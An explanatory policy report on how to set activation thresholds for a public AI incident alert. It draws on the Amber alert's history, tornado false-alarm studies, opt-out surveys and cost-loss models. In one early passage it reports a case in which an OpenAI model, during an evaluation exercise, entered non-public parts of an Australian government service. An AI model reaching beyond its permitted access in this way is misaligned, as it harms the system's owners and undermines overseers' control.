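# Activation thresholds for public AI incident alerts, and what the Amber alert shows about keeping them

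## What a public alert for AI incidents would be, and how the Amber alert works

A public AI incident alert would warn people by phone, radio and television that a serious incident involving an artificial intelligence (AI) system is under way. An AI incident here means an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or nearly causes it. Governments already broadcast warnings for tornadoes, floods and other emergencies. In the United States, police also use these channels to ask for help finding abducted children, through the Amber alert, which dates from 1996. Police and state governments have applied, stretched and rewritten its rules over thirty years, so its history is useful evidence of how an AI alert might fare.

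Any such alert interrupts everyone in an area, and most of those people are in no danger and have nothing to contribute. It helps only as long as people act on it. People may learn to swipe alerts away or turn them off if they are sent for minor events, but an alert held back until the facts are beyond doubt may come too late. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which events qualify. The activation criteria are the written conditions, all of which an event must meet before an alert goes out. The threshold is how serious and how certain an event must be to meet those criteria. The issuing authority is the body that decides whether to send an alert and sends it.

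### Reports, diplomatic notices and public broadcasts

In AI policy, "alert" can refer to several kinds of message, which differ mainly in who receives them. A developer sends an incident report to a regulator, usually because the law requires it. A government sends a diplomatic notice to another government. A public broadcast goes to everyone, including people who never asked for it.

Reading reports is a regulator's job, so a regulator can read many dull ones without taking the next less seriously. A reporting law can therefore set a low threshold. A member of the public who receives an alert can do only a few things: leave a place, stop using a service, disconnect a device, or distrust a familiar voice on the phone. If none of those would help, a broadcast has little purpose, however grave the event. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes,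 2026) describes a case from June 2026 in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. The Australian government needed to know about the incident, but there was nothing the public could have done in response to an alert.

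The US-China "AI alert system" in the news since September 2026 is a diplomatic notice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. TechSpot reported in *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) that it was still unclear which agencies would run the system or what would trigger a notice. Days later, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found the White House announcement no clearer about which incidents would justify using the channel. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the channel one sentence in *Urgent*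 (2026).

A week after that summit, Bessent still described a notification process as something he planned to propose, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026). The talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological threats, but listing these concerns does not set a threshold for notification. By November, Bessent was saying that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Yet on November 17, EconoTimes still found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a notice. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who had argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria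 one country could misread a technical event as an attack.

In the spring of 2026, according to sources cited by TechSpot, a similar misreading nearly led US forces to intercept a Chinese ship. An AI-assisted intelligence report had wrongly suggested that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report again. With stakes like these, it seems unwise to announce a public alert before deciding what triggers it, because whichever official faced the first ambiguous case would have to set the threshold.

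As of February 2026, US federal rules listed four classes of public phone alert, none of them specific to AI incidents. It is not established whether any other country had a public AI alert by December 2026, so calling a proposal the first of its kind would require checking foreign warning systems.

### How an American alert reaches the public

The United States sends public warnings mainly through two systems. The Emergency Alert System interrupts radio and television programs. Wireless Emergency Alerts, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) operates as a supplement, go to capable phones in the area under warning, and people don't have to sign up to get them. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone carriers, the president and thousands of federal, state, tribal, territorial and local bodies can send alerts. The sender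 gives each message an event code, such as the one for a child abduction emergency, and FEMA's gateway passes the message on to broadcasters and carriers.

So the government could warn people about an AI incident with the equipment it already has, but it would have to pick a class of phone alert. The choice matters because carriers may let their customers switch off some classes. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the classes under *Classification* and those that customers may be allowed to switch off under *Subscribers' right to opt out of WEA notifications*.

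| Class of phone alert | Sender or use | Can the phone owner switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| National Alert | The president, the president's designee or the head of FEMA | No |
| Imminent Threat Alert | Emergencies that reach set levels of urgency, severity and certainty | Yes, if the carrier offers the choice |
| Child Abduction Emergency/AMBER Alert | Abducted children | Yes, if the carrier offers the choice |
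| Public Safety Message | Safety advice that accompanies another alert | Yes, if the carrier offers the choice |

An AI incident would fit best in the Imminent Threat class, which already has a threshold. According to a FEMA training page, the urgency must be immediate or expected, the severity extreme or severe, and the certainty observed or likely. These labels come from the Common Alerting Protocol, a data format in which "likely" means a probability above about one half. An AI-run attack on a city's water treatment plant, for example, would meet the threshold if engineers expected unsafe water within the hour.

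The drawback of sending AI alerts as Imminent Threat Alerts is that people who tire of them could turn them off only by turning off the whole class, including tornado warnings. A separate class for AI alerts would avoid this problem, but people could easily turn it off if carriers could offer that choice. People cannot turn off National Alerts, which also preempt all other messages under the *Prioritization* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, while the remaining classes go out in order of arrival. But only the president, a designee or the head of FEMA can send a National Alert, and they seem unlikely to do so for an incident in one county.

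An alert system can have a lower tier, a less intrusive notice for cases that fall short of the full alert. For example, FEMA's glossary of event codes distinguishes an avalanche warning, for conditions that are imminent or occurring, from an avalanche watch, for conditions that are favorable or expected. The watch is not sent to phones.

### Where the Amber alert came from

On January 13, 1996, a stranger dragged nine-year-old Amber Hagerman from her bicycle in Arlington, Texas. She was murdered, and police have never solved the case. Someone had witnessed the abduction, which is rare, and there was credible information about the suspect and his truck. Chuck Fleeger, a retired Texas assistant police chief, recalls in AMBER Advocate's *Amber & AMBER* (2026) that police had no way to get such information to a wide audience quickly. Broadcasters in the Dallas-Fort Worth area worked with local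 police to create an alert system, which they named after Amber. The letters also stand for America's Missing: Broadcast Emergency Response.

The first recovery came in 1998, when an eight-week-old girl was found unharmed 90 minutes after the alert. The PROTECT Act of 2003 made the program national, the Justice Department issued recommended criteria in 2004, and by 2005 every state had a plan. Phone alerts, which can sound in the middle of the night, began only in 2012. When the department recommended its criteria, an Amber alert meant an interrupted television program or a highway sign.

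The Office of Justice Programs, the Justice Department agency that oversees the program, credits Amber alerts with the recovery of 1,312 children by the end of 2025, at least 252 of them through phone alerts. These figures don't show how many alerts went out in all, or how many of the children police would have found anyway, so they are little help in judging whether the threshold is right.

### Who sends an Amber alert, and on what grounds

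The police agency handling the case first judges whether someone has abducted the child and whether the case meets the state's criteria. If so, broadcasters and state transportation officials carry the message, and it may spread further through billboards, lottery displays and internet companies. Phone alerts also depend on a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, because FEMA reserves the Amber class of phone alert for it. If the abductor may have crossed a state line, the state's Amber coordinator asks the other state's coordinator to extend the alert.

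The process for issuing an alert varies by state. In Washington State, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *How WA AMBER Alerts work*, a local agency requests an alert by filling in a standard form. The chief of the Washington State Patrol has final authority over the plan, and a committee that includes broadcasters, sheriffs, police chiefs and emergency managers oversees procedure. Individual decisions still depend heavily on the "best judgment" of local police in the first hours, when they may not know whether they have an abduction, a custody dispute or a child who has wandered off.

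The Justice Department recommends five criteria, and an alert should satisfy all of them:

1. Police reasonably believe that an abduction has occurred. This keeps out runaways and children who are merely lost. Department guidance that FOX 13 Seattle quotes warns that alerts without significant evidence of an abduction could lead to abuse of the system.
2. Police believe that the child is in imminent danger of serious injury or death. A parent who brings a child home a day late may have broken a custody order, but that alone does not put the child's life at risk.
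3. Police have enough descriptive information about the victim and the abduction for an alert to help. Without a face, a vehicle or a license plate, the public has nothing to look for.
4. The child is 17 or younger. A fixed age is easy to check, and a common one makes it simpler for states to honor each other's alerts.
5. Police have entered the child's name and other key data, with a "Child Abduction" flag, in the National Crime Information Center, the national police database. Officers far from the scene can then recognize the child or the suspect.

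These conditions fit the Hagerman case closely, presumably by design. That case had a witnessed abduction, a child in mortal danger and a truck to look for. The requirements of a probable abduction and imminent danger set the threshold for how certain and how serious a case must be. The requirement of a useful description ensures that the public has something to look for. If police have no such description, the recommended criteria rule out an alert, even when a child is in terrible danger. Designers of an AI alert may meet this problem more often than the police do, because a driver can watch for a blue pickup but not for a program misbehaving on a distant server.

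States do not have to adopt any of the five criteria. The PROTECT Act called for voluntary minimum standards, and each state plan sets its own criteria. According to the Office of Justice Programs, most plans follow the recommendations closely, but police do not always follow the plans.

The official reason for being strict is that overuse could leave the public "desensitized" to the alerts. The Office of Justice Programs presents this as a possibility and cites no study. The same worry motivates geotargeting, which means sending phone alerts only to the people most likely to have seen the child.

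Police are also under pressure to issue alerts quickly. Clear criteria are supposed to make them faster as well as more sparing, and AMBER Advocate's *U.S. Department of Justice AMBER Alert Criteria* lists avoiding deadly delays when jurisdictions are confused about the rules as one aim. Fleeger, who now trains Amber coordinators, tells them in AMBER Advocate's magazine that it is better to start the process than to wait for a perfect file. Fleeger also thinks police should assume that a missing child is at risk until evidence suggests otherwise. That is sensible advice for a search, but as a rule for alerting a whole city it would produce a great many alerts.

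### The ways an alert can go wrong

A *false alarm* is an alert for an event that was not happening or was not dangerous. For example, police might broadcast an abduction when the child is safe at a cousin's house. A *miss* is a real emergency for which no alert went out, perhaps because police mistook a kidnapped girl for a runaway.

An *off-criteria alert* is one that the issuing authority sends when the facts known at the time do not meet the written criteria. For example, if police send an Amber alert because a father has kept his son past a custody deadline, with no sign that the boy is in danger, the alert is off-criteria even if the father later proves violent. A false alarm can still follow the rules, and the alert for the sleeping child may have met the criteria on the evidence police had. Anyone reviewing an issuing authority's record has to ask separately whether an alert met the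 criteria and whether it was a false alarm, or the authority will be blamed or credited for luck.

*Alert fatigue* is weaker attention or response caused by the number of alerts, whether true or false. For example, a driver stops reading the license plates after receiving six Amber alerts in a month, all of them genuine. The *cry-wolf effect* is weaker response caused specifically by earlier false alarms, as when a driver ignores today's alert because the children in the last two were never missing. Better checking before each alert would reduce the cry-wolf effect, but it would do little about fatigue if most alerts were already genuine.

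*Threshold drift* is a lasting change in what triggers an alert. It can happen when officials rewrite the criteria, or when they apply the existing criteria more loosely or strictly. For example, a police force that once sent Amber alerts only when a child's life seemed at risk might come to send them for most custody disputes without changing its written plan. Sending alerts that don't meet the criteria counts as drift only if it becomes a habit. Drift can also make alerts harder to trigger. A coordinator who was harshly criticized in public over a false alarm may start to demand proof that the plan does not require.

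## Whether false and frequent alerts make people stop responding

Strict activation criteria sometimes prevent an alert for a child in real danger. Officials justify the criteria by saying that overuse could desensitize the public. If alerts don't have that effect, or have it only when they are very frequent, the designer of an AI alert can set a lower threshold.

People might stop responding because of false alarms (the cry-wolf effect) or because they get too many alerts (alert fatigue). Researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect mostly through tornado warnings and alert fatigue mostly through phone alerts, so both provide only indirect evidence about AI alerts.

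### Trust after false alarms

If false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, the effect should be easy to see with tornado warnings, because most of them are false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* by Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reports that about 75 percent of the tornado warnings issued by the National Weather Service in the United States are false alarms, and that forecasters still fail to warn of about three in ten confirmed tornadoes.

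Many weather safety professionals believe that false and frequent alerts make people stop responding. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, connect this belief with the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on false alarms. Laboratory findings partly support it. In experimental work that Bliss published in 1995, people responded to alarms in proportion to how probable they thought the danger was. But people first have to learn how unreliable an alarm is. A laboratory participant can hear dozens of alarms in an afternoon, while the average participant in Lim and colleagues' surveys lived in a county that had received about 13 tornado warnings in five years.

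The most worrying evidence from outside the laboratory is a 2009 study by two economists, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, who compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, even after Simmons and Sutter controlled for the frequency and intensity of tornadoes and the length of advance warning. Trainor and colleagues put the increase in the likelihood of casualties at 29 to 40 percent, a figure they credit to a 2006 paper by the same pair. However, Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone took shelter, and they acknowledge that their evidence on behavior is indirect. Tornadoes might also be more dangerous for some other reason in the places where forecasters struggle to identify them.

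Ripberger and colleagues proposed loss of trust as a mechanism in 2015. They found that false alarms lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future tornado warning. Missed tornadoes lowered trust too. This complicates the case for strict thresholds, because an authority that sends fewer alerts to protect its credibility will miss more emergencies, which also damages its credibility.

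Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done, whereas Ripberger and colleagues relied on what people said they would do. Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor's team interviewed 804 people by telephone in counties that had had a tornado or a tornado warning within the past month. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. They also trusted local weather forecasters slightly less (a correlation of −0.12). Surprisingly, the actual ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, so perhaps false alarms can reduce trust even when people can't say how many there have been.

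That finding comes from a limited sample. Only 11 percent of the households responded, all of them on landlines, and 31 percent of the respondents were over 65. The interviews also covered only 17 weather events, each in a different county. Everyone in a county shares the same false-alarm ratio, so the study is in effect comparing 17 counties, and other differences between them could explain the result.

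Other researchers have looked for a cry-wolf effect and not found one. In 1998 Dow and Cutter found that earlier false alarms did not significantly affect people's decisions to evacuate for later hurricanes. In 2015 LeClerc and Joslyn reported that lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly affect compliance with winter weather warnings. Their result suggests that an issuing authority may gain little by making its alerts somewhat more accurate, but it does not show what would happen if alerts became much less accurate.

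Lim and colleagues conducted the largest of these studies, surveying about 4,000 adults in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. The false-alarm ratio in the participants' counties averaged about 88 percent. Around 30 percent of participants lived in counties where no warning in the previous five years had been followed by an observed tornado. Yet neither the county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people reported taking protective action.

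Participants estimated on average that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, but their estimates did not correlate with the actual rate in their county. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning, with the odds rising by just under 1 percent for each percentage point in their estimate. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that people who take shelter at every warning notice more often when no tornado comes.

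The survey is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than its size suggests. Only about 1 percent of the participants lived in counties without false alarms, and most lived in counties with very high false-alarm ratios. Lim and colleagues could therefore compare counties with bad records to those with worse ones, but had little data on counties with good records. If people lose most of their trust by the time half of all warnings are false, a survey in these counties would not detect that loss.

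### Why the tornado studies disagree

Researchers have measured false alarms and responses in different ways. Some use the official false-alarm ratio, and others ask people to estimate it. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) asked for estimates and found that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

| Study | False alarms | Response | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Official ratio for the area | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
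| Trainor and colleagues | Official ratio for the county | Action reported within a month | Less action where the ratio was higher |
| Jauernic and van den Broeke | People's own estimate | Likelihood of seeking shelter | Less sheltering among those who perceived more false alarms |
| Lim and colleagues | Official ratio for the county | Action recalled from a past tornado | No detectable effect |
| Lim and colleagues | People's own estimate | Action recalled from a past tornado | Slightly more action among those who perceived more false alarms |

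The choice of measure cannot explain all of the disagreement. Like Trainor and colleagues, Lim and colleagues compared official county false alarm ratios with reported behavior, but they reached the opposite conclusion. Memory may explain some of the difference, because Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific, recent event, while many of Lim and colleagues' participants may have been recalling a tornado from years earlier.

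The public and the Weather Service also define false alarms differently. If a tornado touches down outside the area or period of the warning, the Weather Service counts the warning as false. Some people Trainor and colleagues interviewed considered this a near miss. When asked to define a false alarm, 41 percent described an event that did not happen as predicted, and they generally accepted that forecasters had a reason to warn. Another 35 percent described a warning without just cause, and a few of them thought officials had lied. People who gave the second definition also tended to think false alarms were more frequent.

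So the official ratio probably exaggerates how many warnings people hold against the forecasters. Lim and colleagues found that people felt much more relief and gratitude after a tornado false alarm than during the warning itself, and no more anger. This would make sense if they had seen a black sky and heard the wind, and so could tell that the forecasters had a real reason to worry.

Stated intentions are also ambiguous. Fifty-eight percent of Lim and colleagues' participants agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions. But 55 percent agreed that they would seek more information before deciding whether to act, and 38 percent that they would second-guess the next warning. Someone can hold all three views at once, and may therefore delay acting in an emergency.

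Delay might help explain why the studies disagree. A person who spends five minutes checking the television before going to the basement can truthfully say in a survey that they took protective action, but five minutes can be too long. Paul and colleagues, who studied the 2011 tornado in Joplin, Missouri, found that residents of an area with frequent false alarms did not respond to warnings in time. Nautilus describes a similar hesitation in the town of Carnation, where a warning siren has repeatedly gone off in error. One resident said that if it sounded again she would feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. If this reaction is common, false alarms could raise casualties, as Simmons and Sutter found, without much reducing the number of people who say they responded.

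### Annoyance at the number of alerts

The main evidence on alert fatigue comes from a FEMA-sponsored survey of the American public that RAND, a nonprofit research organization, conducted immediately after a nationwide test of Wireless Emergency Alerts in October 2023. The survey, described in RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024), covered who received the test, who knew about the system and who had opted out of which types of alert.

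*Désactiver les alertes d'urgence sans fil* (Douvinet, Cain and Jaffrezic, 2026) reports that 17 percent of 80,171 respondents said they had deliberately turned alerts off. The figure was below 5 percent in six states, between 21 and 24 percent in five others, and 29.5 percent in Texas, the highest in the country. Douvinet and colleagues, who work on public warnings in France, know of no other study that has measured opting out.

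Texas also issues the most Amber alerts. It issued 54 in 2024, more than a quarter of the national total, while California issued 16 and New York 2, according to CBS News Texas' *The Amber Alert has a problem*. People turned off Amber alerts more often than any other type. Among other states, those that had issued more Amber alerts also tended to have higher opt-out rates.

False alarms probably don't explain this pattern. Over a recent five-year period, 4 percent of Amber alerts nationwide were hoaxes, and another 8 percent concerned children who had never been in danger. So about one Amber alert in eight was a false alarm, compared with three in four tornado warnings. Unless the false alarm rate is far higher in Texas than in the country as a whole, Texans are mostly turning off alerts about real cases.

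They may be doing so because few of those cases concern them. Andrew Parker, one of the RAND researchers, told CBS News Texas that Texas usually sends Amber alerts to the entire state, while most states choose a smaller region. He compared alerting El Paso about a child in Texarkana to alerting Maine about a child in Virginia. The number of alerts a phone receives depends on the area each alert covers as well as on the total. If Texas sent all 54 alerts to every phone, each owner would get about one a week. If each alert went to a random tenth of the state's phones, the average owner would get five or six a year, with no change in the threshold.

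Fatigue is a plausible but unproven explanation for the opt-out rates. Parker's colleague Rachel Steratore stressed in *Do Alerts Really Work?*, an episode of The Alerting Authority podcast, that the survey found correlations and did not establish causes. People who got their phones through subsidy or discount programs were almost three times as likely to have opted out as other people, and younger adults opted out more than older ones. Young people may be quicker to change their phone settings. They were also less likely to have heard of Wireless Emergency Alerts before the test, and people who don't know who is sending an alert have less reason to keep it. Jeannette Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, told Congress in December 2025 that opting out and fatigue seem closely related but that researchers do not know whether one causes the other (*Effective Alerts and Warnings*,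 written testimony, Sutton, 2025).

Sutton and Wood (2025), in *Opting Out*, analyzed accounts from emergency managers and members of the public to learn what people mean when they complain of too many alerts. Douvinet and colleagues report that 122 managers were interviewed and 2,204 people answered an online survey. Sutton and Wood traced fatigue to how often alerts came, how relevant they were and what the messages contained. People described the mental strain of staying vigilant, fear and its physical effects, and the effort of repeatedly deciding whether to act. Some became desensitized, some complained and some opted out. The study helps identify causes, but it does not estimate how many extra alerts it takes before a given share of the public stops responding.

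If relevance and content matter as much as frequency, some fatigue has nothing to do with the threshold. A complete warning includes the sender, the danger, the location, the timing and what people should do. Sutton cites a review of phone alerts sent between 2012 and 2022 in which only 8.5 percent contained all five elements. Cain, Sutton and colleagues (2026) report that the vast majority of Amber phone messages have also been incomplete. A message that leaves people wondering what to do may annoy them even if the emergency justified sending it. In that case, an issuing authority that responded to complaints by tightening its criteria would still be sending incomplete messages.

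People may also tolerate frequent alerts if the alerts are relevant to them. Romania sent 7,158 phone alerts in 2023 and 2024, and 85 percent of them were about bears, according to Douvinet and colleagues. People with a bear nearby have good reason to want an alert. Without a survey of opting out in Romania, we cannot tell whether people there appreciate the alerts or have turned them off.

A single alert can anger people. When an Amber alert went to phones across California in August 2013, the phrase "Amber Alert" appeared in more than 160,000 tweets within hours, Connecticut Public (2013) reported. The tweets were negative overall, but fear was far more common than irritation. More than 21,000 contained the word "scared," and about 1,700 contained "annoying." A lobbyist for the wireless industry was already worried that people would treat the alerts like car alarms, or opt out.

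Complaints also followed a statewide Blue Alert in Texas in October 2024. Police use Blue Alerts to find people suspected of seriously injuring or killing an officer. Even when the attack is real and the suspect is dangerous, people may object that the alert is irrelevant to them, since most people in a state the size of Texas are hundreds of miles away. However, complaints are a poor measure of how many people stop responding, because some people who complain will keep their alerts on and others will turn them off without complaining.

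People sometimes receive more alerts than officials send. During a tsunami threat in 2025, New Zealand's emergency management agency issued two phone alerts, but some phones sounded several times in the middle of the night, according to the country's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025). An authority that counts only the alerts it issues could badly underestimate how tired of them people are.

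### Why opting out is worse than ignoring an alert

A driver who ignores one Amber alert may still read the next, perhaps because it mentions a familiar street, but a driver who has opted out won't receive it. AT&T says phones come with all alerts on except state and local tests, so people have to change their settings to stop the alerts and change them again to restore them. Few people who opt out are likely to turn the alerts back on until they hear of an emergency they missed.

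Annoyance with one kind of alert can also lead people to turn off others. The RAND researchers found an apparent "spillover effect" in Texas, where people had also turned off other kinds of alert at higher rates, including warnings of imminent threats and severe weather. People who are tired of Amber alerts may turn off every alert they can find in the menu. Or the same states may send too many alerts of every kind, in which case Amber alerts would be only part of the cause.

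Sutton told Congress that people who turn off alerts because of a badly written message in their home state will also miss warnings when they travel to another. State legislatures have created more than 40 types of named alert for missing people, in addition to the national Amber and Ashanti alerts (the latter for missing adults in danger). An authority that sends too many alerts uses up attention that other authorities also need, so it bears only part of the harm. Even a very cautious authority issuing AI alerts would start with an audience that other authorities' alerts had already reduced.

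The floods in central Texas in July 2025 are often cited as an example of this danger. At least 121 people had died when The Independent reported that flood warnings had not reached some residents and campers because they had silenced notifications, had no cell service or did not have their phones with them. Many people recalled sleeping through the alerts, which Red River Radio (2025) attributed largely to alerts for missing children, injured officers and severe storms mostly sounding alike. One witness told CBS News Texas that some people might have acted differently if they had known the alert was a weather warning and not, perhaps, another Amber alert.

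These accounts make the spillover plausible, but they cannot show how many deaths it caused. The flood struck while people were asleep, and some had no signal. Someone who slept through a warning might have slept through it even if it had been the first alert of the year.

Canada does not let people opt out of its national phone alerts. People keep receiving the alerts, but they can still ignore them or switch off their phones at night. A gentler approach is to make the less urgent alerts less intrusive. According to Sutton, the FCC has approved a way to send phone alerts without the alarm tone, although it was unclear in December 2025 when phones would fully support it.

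### What a designer may assume about each effect

A designer can reasonably assume that one false alarm will do little harm and that a long run of them will do more. None of the tornado studies found that people stopped responding altogether, although about three-quarters of the warnings were false. But in a briefing on false alarms and near misses, the UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) concluded that warnings about hazards with high false-alarm ratios become less effective at prompting early action over time. Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures are the most serious evidence for that view, but they cannot be converted directly into a percentage of people who will ignore the next alert.

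The pessimistic end of this range seems the safer assumption for an AI alert. People forgive many tornado false alarms because they can see the storm. But if officials warn a city that an AI-run attack is about to contaminate its water, and engineers stop the attack in time, residents will see only clean tap water. Unless someone explains convincingly what happened, many of them will probably think officials had no just cause for the alert. The Weather Service has no regular way of telling people that a tornado warning was a false alarm or why, and an AI alert system would need one much more.

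The effect of alert volume is easier to bound. If volume explained the entire difference in opt-out rates between Texas and the states with the lowest rates, heavy use would reduce the audience by about 25 percentage points. The loss for an AI alert in the Imminent Threat class would probably be smaller, because age, income and awareness also affect opting out, and many people in the Texas figure have turned off only Amber alerts. The opt-out survey does not measure how many people leave their alerts on but no longer read them, and these people would add to the loss.

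Douvinet and colleagues count more than 96,000 phone alerts sent by US authorities between 2012 and 2025, so an AI alert that went out once or twice a year would add almost nothing to the total. Alert fatigue is therefore a weak reason to make a rare AI alert even rarer, though it is a good reason to keep each one local and to avoid waking people who can do nothing until morning. The risk of false alarms is the stronger reason for strict criteria, and it affects how certain officials must be before they send an alert. The certainty required also depends on the harm from failing to send one, including the trust people lose when no warning comes.

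## How to calculate where the threshold should lie

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a warning is worth its cost. Let C be the cost of alerting, which is mostly the time and money people spend responding. Let L be the loss that an alert would avert, and p the probability that the emergency is real. If officials stay silent, the expected loss is p times L. If they send an alert, the cost is C whether or not the emergency is real. Alerting is therefore cheaper on average whenever

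p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. Running up the hill costs six villagers an hour's work each, at $10 an hour, for a total of $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. C/L is 0.1, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. Up to 90 percent of his cries could then be false alarms, and the villagers would still do better by running every time.

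Some analysts penalize only mistakes. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on computer security alerts, assigns a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 10 to a miss, and none to a correct alert. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the two versions of the rule give nearly the same threshold.

### The case for a low threshold

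A serious AI incident could do so much harm that C/L would be tiny. Suppose that telling a city not to drink its tap water costs $2 million in disruption, and that the warning would prevent $200 million worth of illness if an AI-run attack had contaminated the supply. Officials should then send the alert whenever the probability of such an attack exceeds 1 percent, even though up to 99 in 100 such alerts might be false.

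The strongest argument against strict criteria comes from the cost-loss rule. The Imminent Threat class of phone alert requires a probability above about one half, which makes sense under the rule only if the alert costs about half as much as the harm it would prevent. For a warning about tap water, that requirement looks far too strict.

Other fields use similar reasoning. The method in *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) triggers warnings while the risk of collapse is still fairly low, because a collapse usually costs far more than traffic delays. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018) reexamined the signals that American intelligence had before the attack on Pearl Harbor. They think their method might have given decision makers valuable information, because the consequences were so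 large even though the probability of any particular attack was fairly low.

However, L is the loss that the alert would avert, not the total harm, so it is close to zero when the public can do nothing useful. The rule also assumes that officials can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance, which is hard when few such events have happened, and that people will respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first.

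### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the condition it tests for is rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives a medical example. A test is right 99 percent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of them test positive. But 1 percent of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real, here one in 10,000.

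The same arithmetic applies to alerts. Let b be the base rate among the reports that reach an issuing authority, d the share of real emergencies that meet the criteria, and f the share of other reports that wrongly meet them. Then

share of alerts that are true = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When b is very small, the result depends much more on f than on d. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that caught all 20 could wrongly flag only one innocent record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be true. With 100 false alarms a day, only about 2 percent of alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected nobody to bother responding to them.

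### Models in which people learn from false alarms

The basic rule treats people's response as fixed. In *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, built a more complete model by combining models of the signals, how people respond given their memory of earlier alerts, and the consequences. The best threshold depends on all three. A lower threshold gives people more time to act, but it also produces more false alerts, which weaken later responses. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell later compared the problem to setting a smoke alarm. People may switch off an alarm that is too sensitive, but if it is not sensitive enough, the fire may grow too large before anyone acts.

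Roulston and Smith worked out how much this could matter. In their simplest version, the share of people who respond equals the threshold, so officials who alert at a probability of 30 percent get a 30 percent response. Forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. If responding costs almost nothing, the loss that alerts avert is proportional to

t(1 − t²)

where t is the threshold. The first factor is the response, which grows as officials become stricter. The second reflects the harm covered by alerts, which shrinks as they become stricter. The product is largest when t is 1/√3, or about 58 percent. The basic rule would put the threshold near zero, so allowing for people's reactions changes the answer completely.

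This apparent support for strict criteria rests on generous assumptions. Officials would rarely be confident about a rare kind of emergency, so Roulston and Smith also modelled cases in which confident forecasts were rare. With C/L at 1 percent, raising the threshold cut expected costs by more than half in the best case, where confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant of false alarms. Where confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant, it cut them by less than 5 percent, because such people respond only to near-certain alerts and officials almost never have one to send. An AI alert could easily face the same problem, in which case a stricter threshold would help little.

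*Socio-meteorology* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2021) simulates a flood warning system that gains trust after each correct warning and loses it after each false alarm or miss. Even when responding cost nothing, a fairly high threshold kept losses lowest, because each false alarm left people less prepared for the next flood. The best threshold was higher if false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. The choice of threshold also mattered more where floods were rare, because few people there remembered the last flood and their preparedness depended more on trusting the warnings. AI emergencies would presumably be like rare floods in this respect.

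Neither model can give a numerical threshold for an AI alert. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data do not fully support their equation for trust, and Roulston and Smith call the relation between false alarms and compliance "poorly understood". The surveys of tornado warnings conflict on whether false alarms affect compliance. The models do show that a threshold above C/L can be reasonable even when false alarms cost nothing directly.

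### A worked comparison of loose and strict criteria

The following example uses invented numbers. An issuing authority receives 1,000 candidate reports a year, of which 5 concern real emergencies. It can choose between loose and strict criteria. Any fractions are averages over many years.

| | Loose criteria | Strict criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real emergencies that pass | 95% | 70% |
| Share of other reports that wrongly pass | 5% | 0.2% |
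| True alerts a year | 4.75 | 3.5 |
| False alerts a year | About 50 | About 2 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9% | 64% |

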